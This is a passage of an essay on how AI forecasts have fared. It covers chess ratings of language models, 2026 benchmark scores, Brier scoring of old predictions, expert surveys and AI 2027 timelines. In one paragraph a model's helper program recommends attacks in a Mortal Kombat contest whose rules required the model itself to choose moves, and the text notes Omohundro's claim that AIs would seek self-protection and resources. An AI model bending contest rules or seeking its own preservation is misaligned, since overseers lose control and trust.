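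It is safer to compare ratings within one scale. On the Lichess scale, the median FIDE Master, a title one rank below International Master, is rated 2470, about 270 points above Gemini. The best general models in these tests were therefore strong amateurs at most. On LLM Chess, the top rating rose from 758 in the December 2025 paper to 1532 in May 2026. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, chess programs took more than a decade to gain that many points.

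Puzzle scores rose quickly too. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 positions generated by a program, so models cannot have seen the answers online. Each has a single best move, according to Stockfish. In December 2025 every leading model solved fewer than 40 per cent. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 64 per cent, according to The Aggregate Digest. Five people rated between 1700 and 2400 tried samples of 20 puzzles and solved between 40 and 75 per cent. Their samples were slightly harder than the full set and too small for a precise comparison, but the model was clearly within the range of good human players.

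### Language models with help from an engine

These results are for models that choose their own moves. A language model that can run other software could start Stockfish and copy its moves. Chessdom reported that Stockfish's rating, on the scale used for chess engines, had passed 3700 by August 2025. The combination could beat anyone at chess and also discuss poetry, but this would not support Hofstadter's speculation, because Stockfish would win just as often without the language model.

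It can be hard to tell which part of a system is making the decisions. Freedom Bunker's *FINISH HIM* (2026) describes a contest in the video game Mortal Kombat II between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Each model wrote a program to help it play, but the rules required the model itself to choose the moves. Claude's program recommended a particular combination of attacks in certain situations, so the organiser had the advice replaced with plain facts and restarted the final.

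The Princeton team built QUEEN to explain good moves in ordinary language. It connects a small language model to a neural network from the engine Leela Chess Zero, so that the language model can use the network's internal representation of the position. QUEEN then trains on explanations that combine its own analyses of the positions after its most promising moves, with the engine Stockfish filtering out errors. It reached a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on Lichess. Leela's network alone was rated 2987.

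Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) claims that removing the Leela network lowers QUEEN's rating by 2,183 points. That figure compares two different stages of training, because the team tested the removal on an early version rated 1782, not on the finished system. The 514 rating is also imprecise, because the team gave it to a system that lost all 32 games. Still, the early version depended heavily on the Leela network.

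Leela's network chooses moves without searching and is still nearly 800 points stronger than Gemini, so lack of search is only part of the reason general models play worse than engines. The network has also had far more chess training, and better training, because its makers trained it to find good moves and not just likely ones. Even language models with special chess training still play worse than engines. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) found that engines clearly outperformed every openly available one it tested.

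Hofstadter expected that only a generally intelligent program would be able to beat everyone at chess. Instead, narrow programs became unbeatable first, and the much more general systems that followed were weaker players. Language models fit one part of his argument better than Deep Blue did, because they can step outside a game and explain, for example, why a bishop can never reach a square of the other colour. But their ability to discuss poetry comes from training on poetry, so it does not show that mastering chess requires the ability to think about everything else.

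### General ability in late 2026

Chess is a poor measure of how general these systems are, so researchers use other tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules, make a plan and carry it out. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, people reliably score above 90 per cent, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol, three months later, scored 7.8 per cent. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent, and in September OpenAI announced a score of 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

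Part of this rise came from changes in how testers ran the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent when it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise old material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026), which runs the test, gave Astra 62.7 per cent on its standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on one with OpenAI's own tools for managing memory. It is reasonable to let a model keep its earlier reasoning, since people remember theirs, but the higher scores measure the model and its software together.

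Practice on similar puzzles may also have helped. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 beat its predecessor by a much smaller margin, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematical problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on it in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent that June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI reported 98 per cent for Astra. Few professional mathematicians could come close to that score. But people chose the problems, and each has a definite answer that a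 computer can check, which is not true of most intellectual work.

Other tests exposed weaknesses that an ordinary adult would not have. Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 play the same board game 30 times, and they did not get better at avoiding its main form of attack. All three are older than Astra, so newer models may do better. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the best models won more than 90 per cent of games at the card game's easiest setting but at most 20 per cent at its hardest. R&D World describes AI agents that spent six days on research projects and wrote papers that reviewers rejected. The rejections show a real limit, but they are not evidence against human-level AI, because most adults could not write a publishable research paper either.

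People disagree about whether any of these systems is human-level. In a comment that OpenAI quoted, the ARC Prize Foundation described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity" on one test, ARC-AGI-3, but the foundation also said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. There is a strong case that the systems' best work is already better than an ordinary adult's. But a human-level AI must also be able to do ordinary intellectual work in every field, including learning a job through practice, and nobody has shown that any system can. No single event could settle this question the way the 1997 match settled the one about chess.

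### Whether human-level AI was centuries away

Hofstadter recalled that he had once expected computers to take "hundreds of years" to come anywhere near the human mind. That expectation was wrong if coming near means doing things that had seemed to require a human mind. Less than fifty years after his book came out, computers could hold a conversation on almost any subject, translate, write passable verse and solve problems that most mathematicians cannot.

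If he meant full human-level AI, the expectation has not been proved wrong, because it is not clear that such a system exists. It could still prove right if progress stopped for a very long time. But it was easier to believe in 1979, because no machine could do any of these things. Hofstadter also cared whether computers would come near the human mind by having feelings or being conscious. That question is also unsettled, and it cannot be resolved with chess ratings or test scores.

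## How to judge an old AI forecast

Hofstadter's "hundreds of years" is hard to judge because he recalled it decades later and never said what would count as coming near the human mind. Many old forecasts have similar faults. It helps to take each one through the same steps:

1. Find the original wording and read the text around it.
2. Write down the event and the deadline.
3. Separate the claims about when the event will happen, how it will come about and what it will mean.
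4. Decide the resolution, which is whether the event happened and, if so, when.
5. Measure the error.
6. Check whether the forecaster's reasons held.

### The steps applied to Simon's chess forecast

Later accounts have changed Simon's forecast in small ways. The University of Alberta's *ComputerChess History* describes a 1958 prediction that machines would defeat all humans within ten years. The website AGIRecord quotes Simon's sentence but dates it to 1958 and gives 1968 as the deadline. Both accounts use the year the forecast was published, not the year of the talk. The Alberta history also slightly overstates the forecast, because Simon predicted that a machine would be world champion, not that machines would defeat everyone.

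The rest of the talk matters too. When Rapaport asked about the forecast, Simon (1998) advised him to read the entire article to understand the reasons for it, and added that those reasons had nothing to do with the Turing test. Forecasters' later statements deserve less weight than what they wrote at the time. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) recommend ignoring later justifications, because people unconsciously misremember their failed forecasts as correct.

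Simon's deadline is 14 November 1967, or a few months later if the ten years run from publication. What counts as success is less clear because machines cannot hold the title, but the nearest equivalent is beating the champion in a match. A judge sympathetic to Simon could accept a win in a single game, which a machine achieved in 1996, while a harsher judge could require a program to be rated above every person, which happened in about 2006. Armstrong and colleagues warn against reinterpreting a claim in this way to suit one's opinion of it.

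Simon's sentence about chess gives only an event and a date. His views on method and significance appear elsewhere in the talk and should be judged separately.

The forecast failed. Deep Blue won 39½ years after the talk, which was 29½ years late and about four times as long as Simon expected. The ratio is more useful for comparing forecasts, since an error of 29½ years would be small in a forecast of 300 years. Using 1996 or 2006 as the end date would make the wait about 38 or 49 years, and Simon's forecast would still be far too early.

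His reasons did not hold either. The University of Alberta page attributes the failure to a gross underestimate of how complex human thought is and how hard it is to model. That explains why heuristics did not produce a champion in ten years, but not why it took another thirty years, because the machine that finally won did not model human thought.

Hindsight makes it hard to judge whether Simon was unreasonable in 1957. Muehlhauser imagined forecasting AI in those years and thought he might well have shared the optimism if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thought he would probably have been closer to Shannon's caution. This is a guess about himself, but it suggests that the evidence against the optimists was available to anyone who looked for it.

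### Scoring forecasts that give probabilities

A forecaster who states a probability can be right or wrong by degrees. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a group of experts who were 90 per cent sure that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by a certain date. It did not, so they score 0.9², or 0.81. If they had said 50 per cent, they would have scored 0.25.

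You can learn little from one score, because unlikely things sometimes happen. If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90 per cent chance and nine of them happen, those nine score 0.01 each and the other scores 0.81, for an average of 0.09. Someone who claims no knowledge and says 50 per cent every time always averages 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average would have scored better by doing the same.

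Squaring the difference also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the score she should expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared difference between the probability she states and the one she believes, plus a part that depends only on her belief. She cannot change the second part, and the first is smallest when she states what she believes. If she believes an event is 70 per cent likely, she should expect a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 100 per cent.

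Nobody can score Simon this way, because he gave no probability. His score would be 0.36 if he privately put his chess forecast at 60 per cent, and 0.98 if he put it at 99 per cent. Hofstadter called his answer about chess a speculation, which suggests he had some doubt, but we can't tell how much. He also gave no date after which his forecast would count as correct.

We can at least put a limit on the Brier scores of some old forecasts. In 1965 I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century. He gave it a probability above one half and it did not appear, so his score was worse than 0.25. If David Levy and his opponents both made their 1968 bet to make money, each side thought it would probably win, so Levy scored better than 0.25 and his opponents scored worse.

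### Why failed forecasts tend to be short

A forecast that something will happen soon can be proved wrong quickly, while a forecast of a distant date can fail that soon only if the event comes early. Someone who predicted in 2000 that human-level AI would arrive by 2020 was wrong, but a prediction of 2100 has not yet been tested unless human-level AI already exists. A reader commenting on *AI prediction case study 2 Dreyfus's artificial alchemy* wrote that "never" is testable but "ever" isn't. One counterexample refutes "never", as Deep Blue showed with Hofstadter's and Kasparov's predictions, while a person who says "some day" can always ask for more time.

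A list of failed forecasts tends to overrepresent short ones, because they come due sooner. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* illustrates this with an invented example, simplified here. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people forecast human-level AI, one in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year forecasts have failed, along with two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failed forecasts average about 17 years and the whole set averages 20, even though people made the same three forecasts each time.

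Selection bias arises when the forecasts people collect or remember are not typical of those made. A history of failed AI forecasts will make AI researchers look more impatient than they were, even if every entry is accurate.

### A database of 95 forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to judge forecasts of human-level AI in bulk. Two researchers had searched the literature since 1950 for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and had found 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something near it. Armstrong reduced each to a single year by a few rules:

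- for a range, he took the midpoint;
- for a year with a 50 per cent chance, he took that year;
- for a group of experts, he took the median answer;
- for a date for partial AI or superintelligence, with no other estimate, he took the date unchanged.

Simple rules like these can misrepresent what people meant. The first would turn McCarthy's 1977 estimate of "five to 500 years" into a forecast for 2229. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could yield dates 50 years apart, although the speakers probably mean much the same thing.

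The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Still, 21 of the 62 forecasts the paper attributes to experts, and 13 of the other 33, gave a date 16 to 25 years away. A popular explanation is that forecasters prefer such dates because they are near enough to make the work seem important but too far off to embarrass the forecasters during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala called the experts' cluster only weak evidence of such a preference.

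Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predicted a date within five years of their own expected death. AI Impacts, using a later version of the data, found almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how many years away they predicted AI to be.

Fifteen of the forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala studied had already failed, and their predicted waits were similar to those in the whole set. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts objected that forecasts with short waits come due sooner, so the failed ones should have shorter waits than the rest. If the two sets look alike, it argued, recent forecasters must have been giving fewer long waits than earlier ones did.

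Forecasts made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, which could mean that forecasters pay little attention to what happens in the field. But a constant wait can also be reasonable. If the chance of a breakthrough is one in thirty every year, the expected wait is thirty years, however long people have already waited.

### The mistake about experts

The paper's most striking claim was that forecasts by experts were indistinguishable from those by non-experts. Katja Grace discovered that this rested on a misread spreadsheet. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the data had a column for how each person had reached a forecast, but none for expertise. One possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts said. This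 label was on 62 forecasts, the same number that the paper attributed to experts.

The two groups were therefore badly mixed. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the Life article about Shakey, counted as an expert, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter did not. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared in both groups.

Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but still thought experts were poor at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. The experts disagreed widely with one another, and many had already been wrong. Psychologists have also found that people become good at judgements when they make them often and soon learn the results, which forecasters of human-level AI cannot do. The error doesn't affect these arguments, but it invalidates the claim about experts and non-experts. The 2014 paper, published before anyone had noticed the mistake,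 repeats that claim.

Dividing the predictions into better groups shows clear differences. The table combines the medians in AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* with counts from Armstrong's re-analysis of how many predictions put AI 10 to 25 years away and how many put it more than 75 years away.

| Group | Median year, forecasts since 2000 | Waits of 10–25 years | Waits over 75 years |
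|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The last two medians come from only six forecasts each. The difference between the two groups of researchers is better supported, but it does not show which group knows more. People may choose to work on human-level AI because they already expect it soon.

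### Who is in the collection

AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey summaries, repeated forecasts by one person within ten years and entries not about human-level AI, and by adding a few missing ones. That left 65 forecasts. The six from before 1980 all predicted a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so about 1.6 per cent of the time, so the early forecasters were probably unusually optimistic.

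The collectors also recorded only one side of some disagreements. Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* reports that the original data included Kurzweil's "yes" as a forecast but left out Kapor's "no". A collection made this way will lean towards early dates even if opinion is evenly divided.

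Muehlhauser found a more serious problem with the remaining 65 forecasts, about 70 per cent of which came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who formed in the 1990s, and people whom the writer Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Many of the futurists discussed the subject on the same mailing lists, so their forecasts are not independent. MIRI had commissioned the search for forecasts. One of its founders belonged to the futurist circle, and a website MIRI had created published most of Kruel's interviews. Collectors from another part of AI might have found quite different forecasts. Muehlhauser himself found several forecasts missing from the collection, and he advised against drawing strong conclusions from its patterns.

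His criticism also applies to the cluster at 16 to 25 years, which may reflect how people in general forecast AI or only how these circles did.

### Judging the argument as well as the date

In the 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues examined five famous texts more closely. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. The organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language or form concepts. They were leading experts who had solved hard problems in computing before, and they divided the problem sensibly. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the organisers' forecast would have seemed the most reliable one available, but it was badly wrong.

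Dreyfus had none of these advantages. He was a philosopher contradicting the experts, yet the paper finds many of his criticisms right, and for the right reasons. Anyone who chose between forecasters by their credentials would have chosen badly. Two cases can't establish a rule, though, and people remember Dreyfus partly because the field did disappoint. A critic who always predicts disappointment will sometimes be right, but Dreyfus deserves credit because he explained which problems would cause it.

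For the paper, nine independent volunteers assessed 172 statements about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. They judged the statement true or weakly true in 42 per cent of assessments and false or weakly false in 46 per cent, and could not classify it in the rest. In reviews that Kurzweil commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. The gap is a good reason not to let forecasters mark their own work. The 42 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, because nobody recorded in 1999 how likely each statement seemed.

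The other two cases concern what a text predicts. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could answer questions in Chinese perfectly without understanding any of it. No machine's performance could refute that, but the paper draws from his reasoning the testable claim that the AI programs of his day would fail because their makers credited them with understanding they lacked. The paper judges this claim correct. Searle might not accept it as his prediction, so a reader should be cautious about attributing it to him. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. The paper finds strong support for the claim that they could, and less for the claim that they would. The same distinction matters when judging Minsky's 1961 statement, which used the word "may."

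### Whether to discount present forecasts

Simon, Minsky and Good all expected too much too soon, but there are better reasons than their failures alone to add some years to any new forecast of human-level AI. People who expect fast progress are more likely to enter the field, and AI Impacts thinks this could make researchers' dates too early by decades. It admits that researchers' greater knowledge might also explain why they differ from other people. People who expect AI soon also have more reason to publish. AI Impacts found that the median date in public statements was less than a decade earlier than in surveys.

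Forecasters still make the same kinds of mistakes as in the 1960s, and for the same two reasons. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one forecaster who expected a score of 75 per cent on a test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 37.2 per cent.

Computer chess shows that discounting a forecast because earlier ones were too optimistic can make it less accurate. The specialists polled in 1989 had seen Simon's prediction fail and Levy win his bet, and their average estimate of when a computer would become champion was eight years too late. Anyone who had multiplied the wait in Kurzweil's ten-year forecast of 1990 by four, as Simon's error suggested, would have expected a champion in 2030, but a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

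AI forecasts have also been less uniformly over-optimistic than the famous quotations suggest. AI Impacts notes that the median predicted wait in Michie's 1972 poll was fifty years, longer than in most surveys since 2005. More recent errors have gone in different directions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus overestimated the growth of computing and the number of publications, but were not similarly over-optimistic about benchmark scores.

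It makes more sense to discount a forecast for its particular weaknesses than for its subject. A date based only on a researcher's feeling needs a wide margin of error in both directions, while one based on a measured trend needs a narrower margin, provided the trend leads to the predicted event. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress from steady work and money, from "insight", which requires a new idea that nobody can schedule. Progress in brute-force chess was mostly grind by the 1980s, so Levy came within three years of the right date when he extended the trend in ratings in 1986. His estimate of 2014, given in the 1989 poll, was much further off. Forecasters who extend a trend in computing power to human-level AI must also show that no new idea is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that they often omit this step.

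## How expert forecasts made since 2016 have fared

Most of the forecasts in MIRI's collection gave one date and no probability, so nobody can score them properly. Since 2016 several groups have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters how likely specific events were to happen by specific dates, many of which have now passed.

### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

In May and June 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. About a fifth of those invited replied, 352 in all. The survey covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. Others estimated the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.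 "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to.

Levermore (2023) scored the median answers to the first version for AI Impacts. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, and estimated from the answers that the researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score, on which lower is better, was 0.21. He compared it with what other forecasts would have scored:

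| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' actual answers | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| The same answers shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |
| 50 per cent for everything | 0.25 |
| Random probabilities | 0.33 |

The researchers therefore judged the overall pace well, but they were worse at judging which tasks would come first. Levermore scored six of the ten milestones reached as 10 per cent forecasts, and those six account for about 70 per cent of the total penalty. These six included writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. The researchers gave eight milestones at least an even chance, and four of those had not happened: beating the best players at StarCraft and at Angry Birds, learning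 Atari games in twenty minutes, and folding laundry. Progress was faster than they expected in text and code and slower in games and robotics.

Someone who had given every milestone a 31 per cent chance would also have scored 0.21, though nobody in 2016 could have known to choose that figure. The shuffled score of 0.31 is also a little misleading, because Levermore shuffled the answers only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. That is still worse than 0.21, so the researchers knew something about which tasks were easier.

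The forecasts were also coarse. For 15 of the 32 milestones, the median estimate of the time until AI would have a 50% chance of success was exactly ten years. Those 15 included writing simple Python programs, which AI could do by 2021, and beating the best human runners over five kilometres.

Levermore's scoring has weaknesses. He rounded probabilities down, so a milestone given a 10 per cent chance within three years and a 50 per cent chance within ten counted as 10 per cent. This made the researchers look more cautious than they were. He could count only what laboratories had disclosed, and some of his judgements were close. He thought the true number of milestones reached could be from 7 to 15. In February 2023 he judged that AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks. Four months later, Asterisk counted that milestone as reached in 2023, the year the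 researchers had predicted.

### The same questions in 2022

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with about 740 respondents, and the forecasts were much less accurate. In Asterisk's grading, nine milestones came earlier than the median answer and none came later. Some had already been met before the survey. A program had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the respondents did not expect one to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

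Asterisk suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, regardless of the current year. If a task sounds about six years away, people will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. If it then happens in 2023, the first answer looks much better than the second, although both came from the same habit. The surveys partly fit this explanation, since the typical predicted date moved three years later over the six years between them. Some of the good score for 2016 was therefore probably luck.

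### How wording changed the answers

The best-known question in these surveys is about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a much higher standard than human-level AI, since no ordinary adult can do every job better than the people who do it for a living. In 2016 the combined forecast was a 50% chance of reaching it by 2061.

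The researchers also estimated when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 2138, 77 years later than their date for every task. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because occupations are made up of tasks. The question about occupations followed a list of particular jobs, which may have led the researchers to think about the hardest one, but nobody has established the reason for the gap.

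Forecasts also depended on whether the question asked for a year or a probability. When Grace's team asked in which year there would be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 40 years away. When they asked how likely it was within 40 years, the median was 30 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent that consistent answers would have given. Levermore checked ten of the milestones and found that asking for a probability produced later forecasts for five, earlier ones for two and no difference for three.

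*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019, with usable forecasts from 296 researchers. It set a lower standard, under which machines had to do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined answer was 2060. The 2016 answers, re-analysed by the same method, gave 2058 for the much harder standard. Yet people asked to name a year gave waits 57 per cent shorter than people asked to give probabilities. The answers seem to have depended more on the form of the question than on what the machine had to do, as one would expect if many respondents made up their minds on the spot.

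The latest survey in the AI Impacts series dates from December 2024, and its results were published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports 1,580 usable responses from almost 20,000 invitations. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had moved to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098. The gap between them had narrowed to 56 years, and Grace's team still could not fully explain it. The team also thought that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals the team sampled.

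### The Metaculus tournament

Conference researchers may know a lot about AI but little about forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, attracts hobbyist forecasters and keeps their scores. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, commissioned a tournament there with prize money and 111 questions on AI progress. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found no overall bias across the 69 questions, but only because opposite errors offset each other. Forecasters overestimated computing and the number of research papers, and underestimated scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. The overestimates may have little to do with AI. One measure of computing was the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends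 on when conferences fall.

The forecasters' accuracy was modest. On each question they spread their probability over a range of possible values, and their log score was above zero if they gave the true value more weight than an even spread would have. About 70 per cent of the forecasts scored above zero. The average score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all such questions on the site, so either the AI questions were harder or people took less care over them. Forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead, but that is too short a period to show whether the same would hold over twenty years.

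### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in 2022 on forecasting catastrophic risks. Hadshar and the institute report that the 169 participants included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Both groups underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, which tested mathematics, general academic knowledge and the understanding of long texts.

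In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the panel's forecasting round from November and December of that year. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the round closed.

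The miss is smaller than it looks, because the test had only 15 problems. The forecast of 14 per cent amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. According to a note below the institute's post, the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added two to the number AI systems had solved. The problems also change from quarter to quarter, and later sets may be harder. The forecast was still too low, since the institute will resolve the question at 33 per cent or more.

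The panel made a similar error in the spring of 2026. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the record was then an hour and a half. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the forecasting round had closed.

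The largest errors were in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the researchers surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of these problems, which mathematicians have yet to validate formally. That November the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and a mathematician had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in a form that a computer can check. If either proof stands, the surveyed researchers' forecast was about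 28 years too late.

Todd belongs to the panel, so he was partly assessing his own forecasts, but he also reports his failures, including the 7 per cent chance he gave AI of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that experts did somewhat better, and that the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Forecasters also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

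Benchmark forecasts can also be too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group that overshot, but advises forecasters as a whole not to change their views much because of it.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and soon far surpass people. They meant it as a plausible fast case. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later. One co-author suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he saw about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

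Progress was at first much slower than the story predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which AI Futures Project assessed its own story, put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the story placed 24 months after publication would take 37 months. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent, which would place the same event 27 to 34 months after publication. The story underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

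AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the date earlier again. Its milestone was the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Lifland's median in August was January 2030, with an 80 per cent range from June 2027 to October 2070.

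### The METR report of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that progress, measured by test scores, was about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the speedup to AI.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such an acceleration below 4 per cent. All of them now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By their definition, a company would, roughly, rather rely on such AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI would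 be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and the company then redacted the most important data as commercially sensitive. The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that progress is accelerating but concedes that results from the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

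In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He uses internal OpenAI figures on the length of research task that AI completes with 80 per cent success. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. His figures and METR's can both be right, because test scores can accelerate while usefulness in daily research lags behind. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to do the messy work too, so Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt an arrival date for one that is derived mainly from test scores.

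### The latest dates

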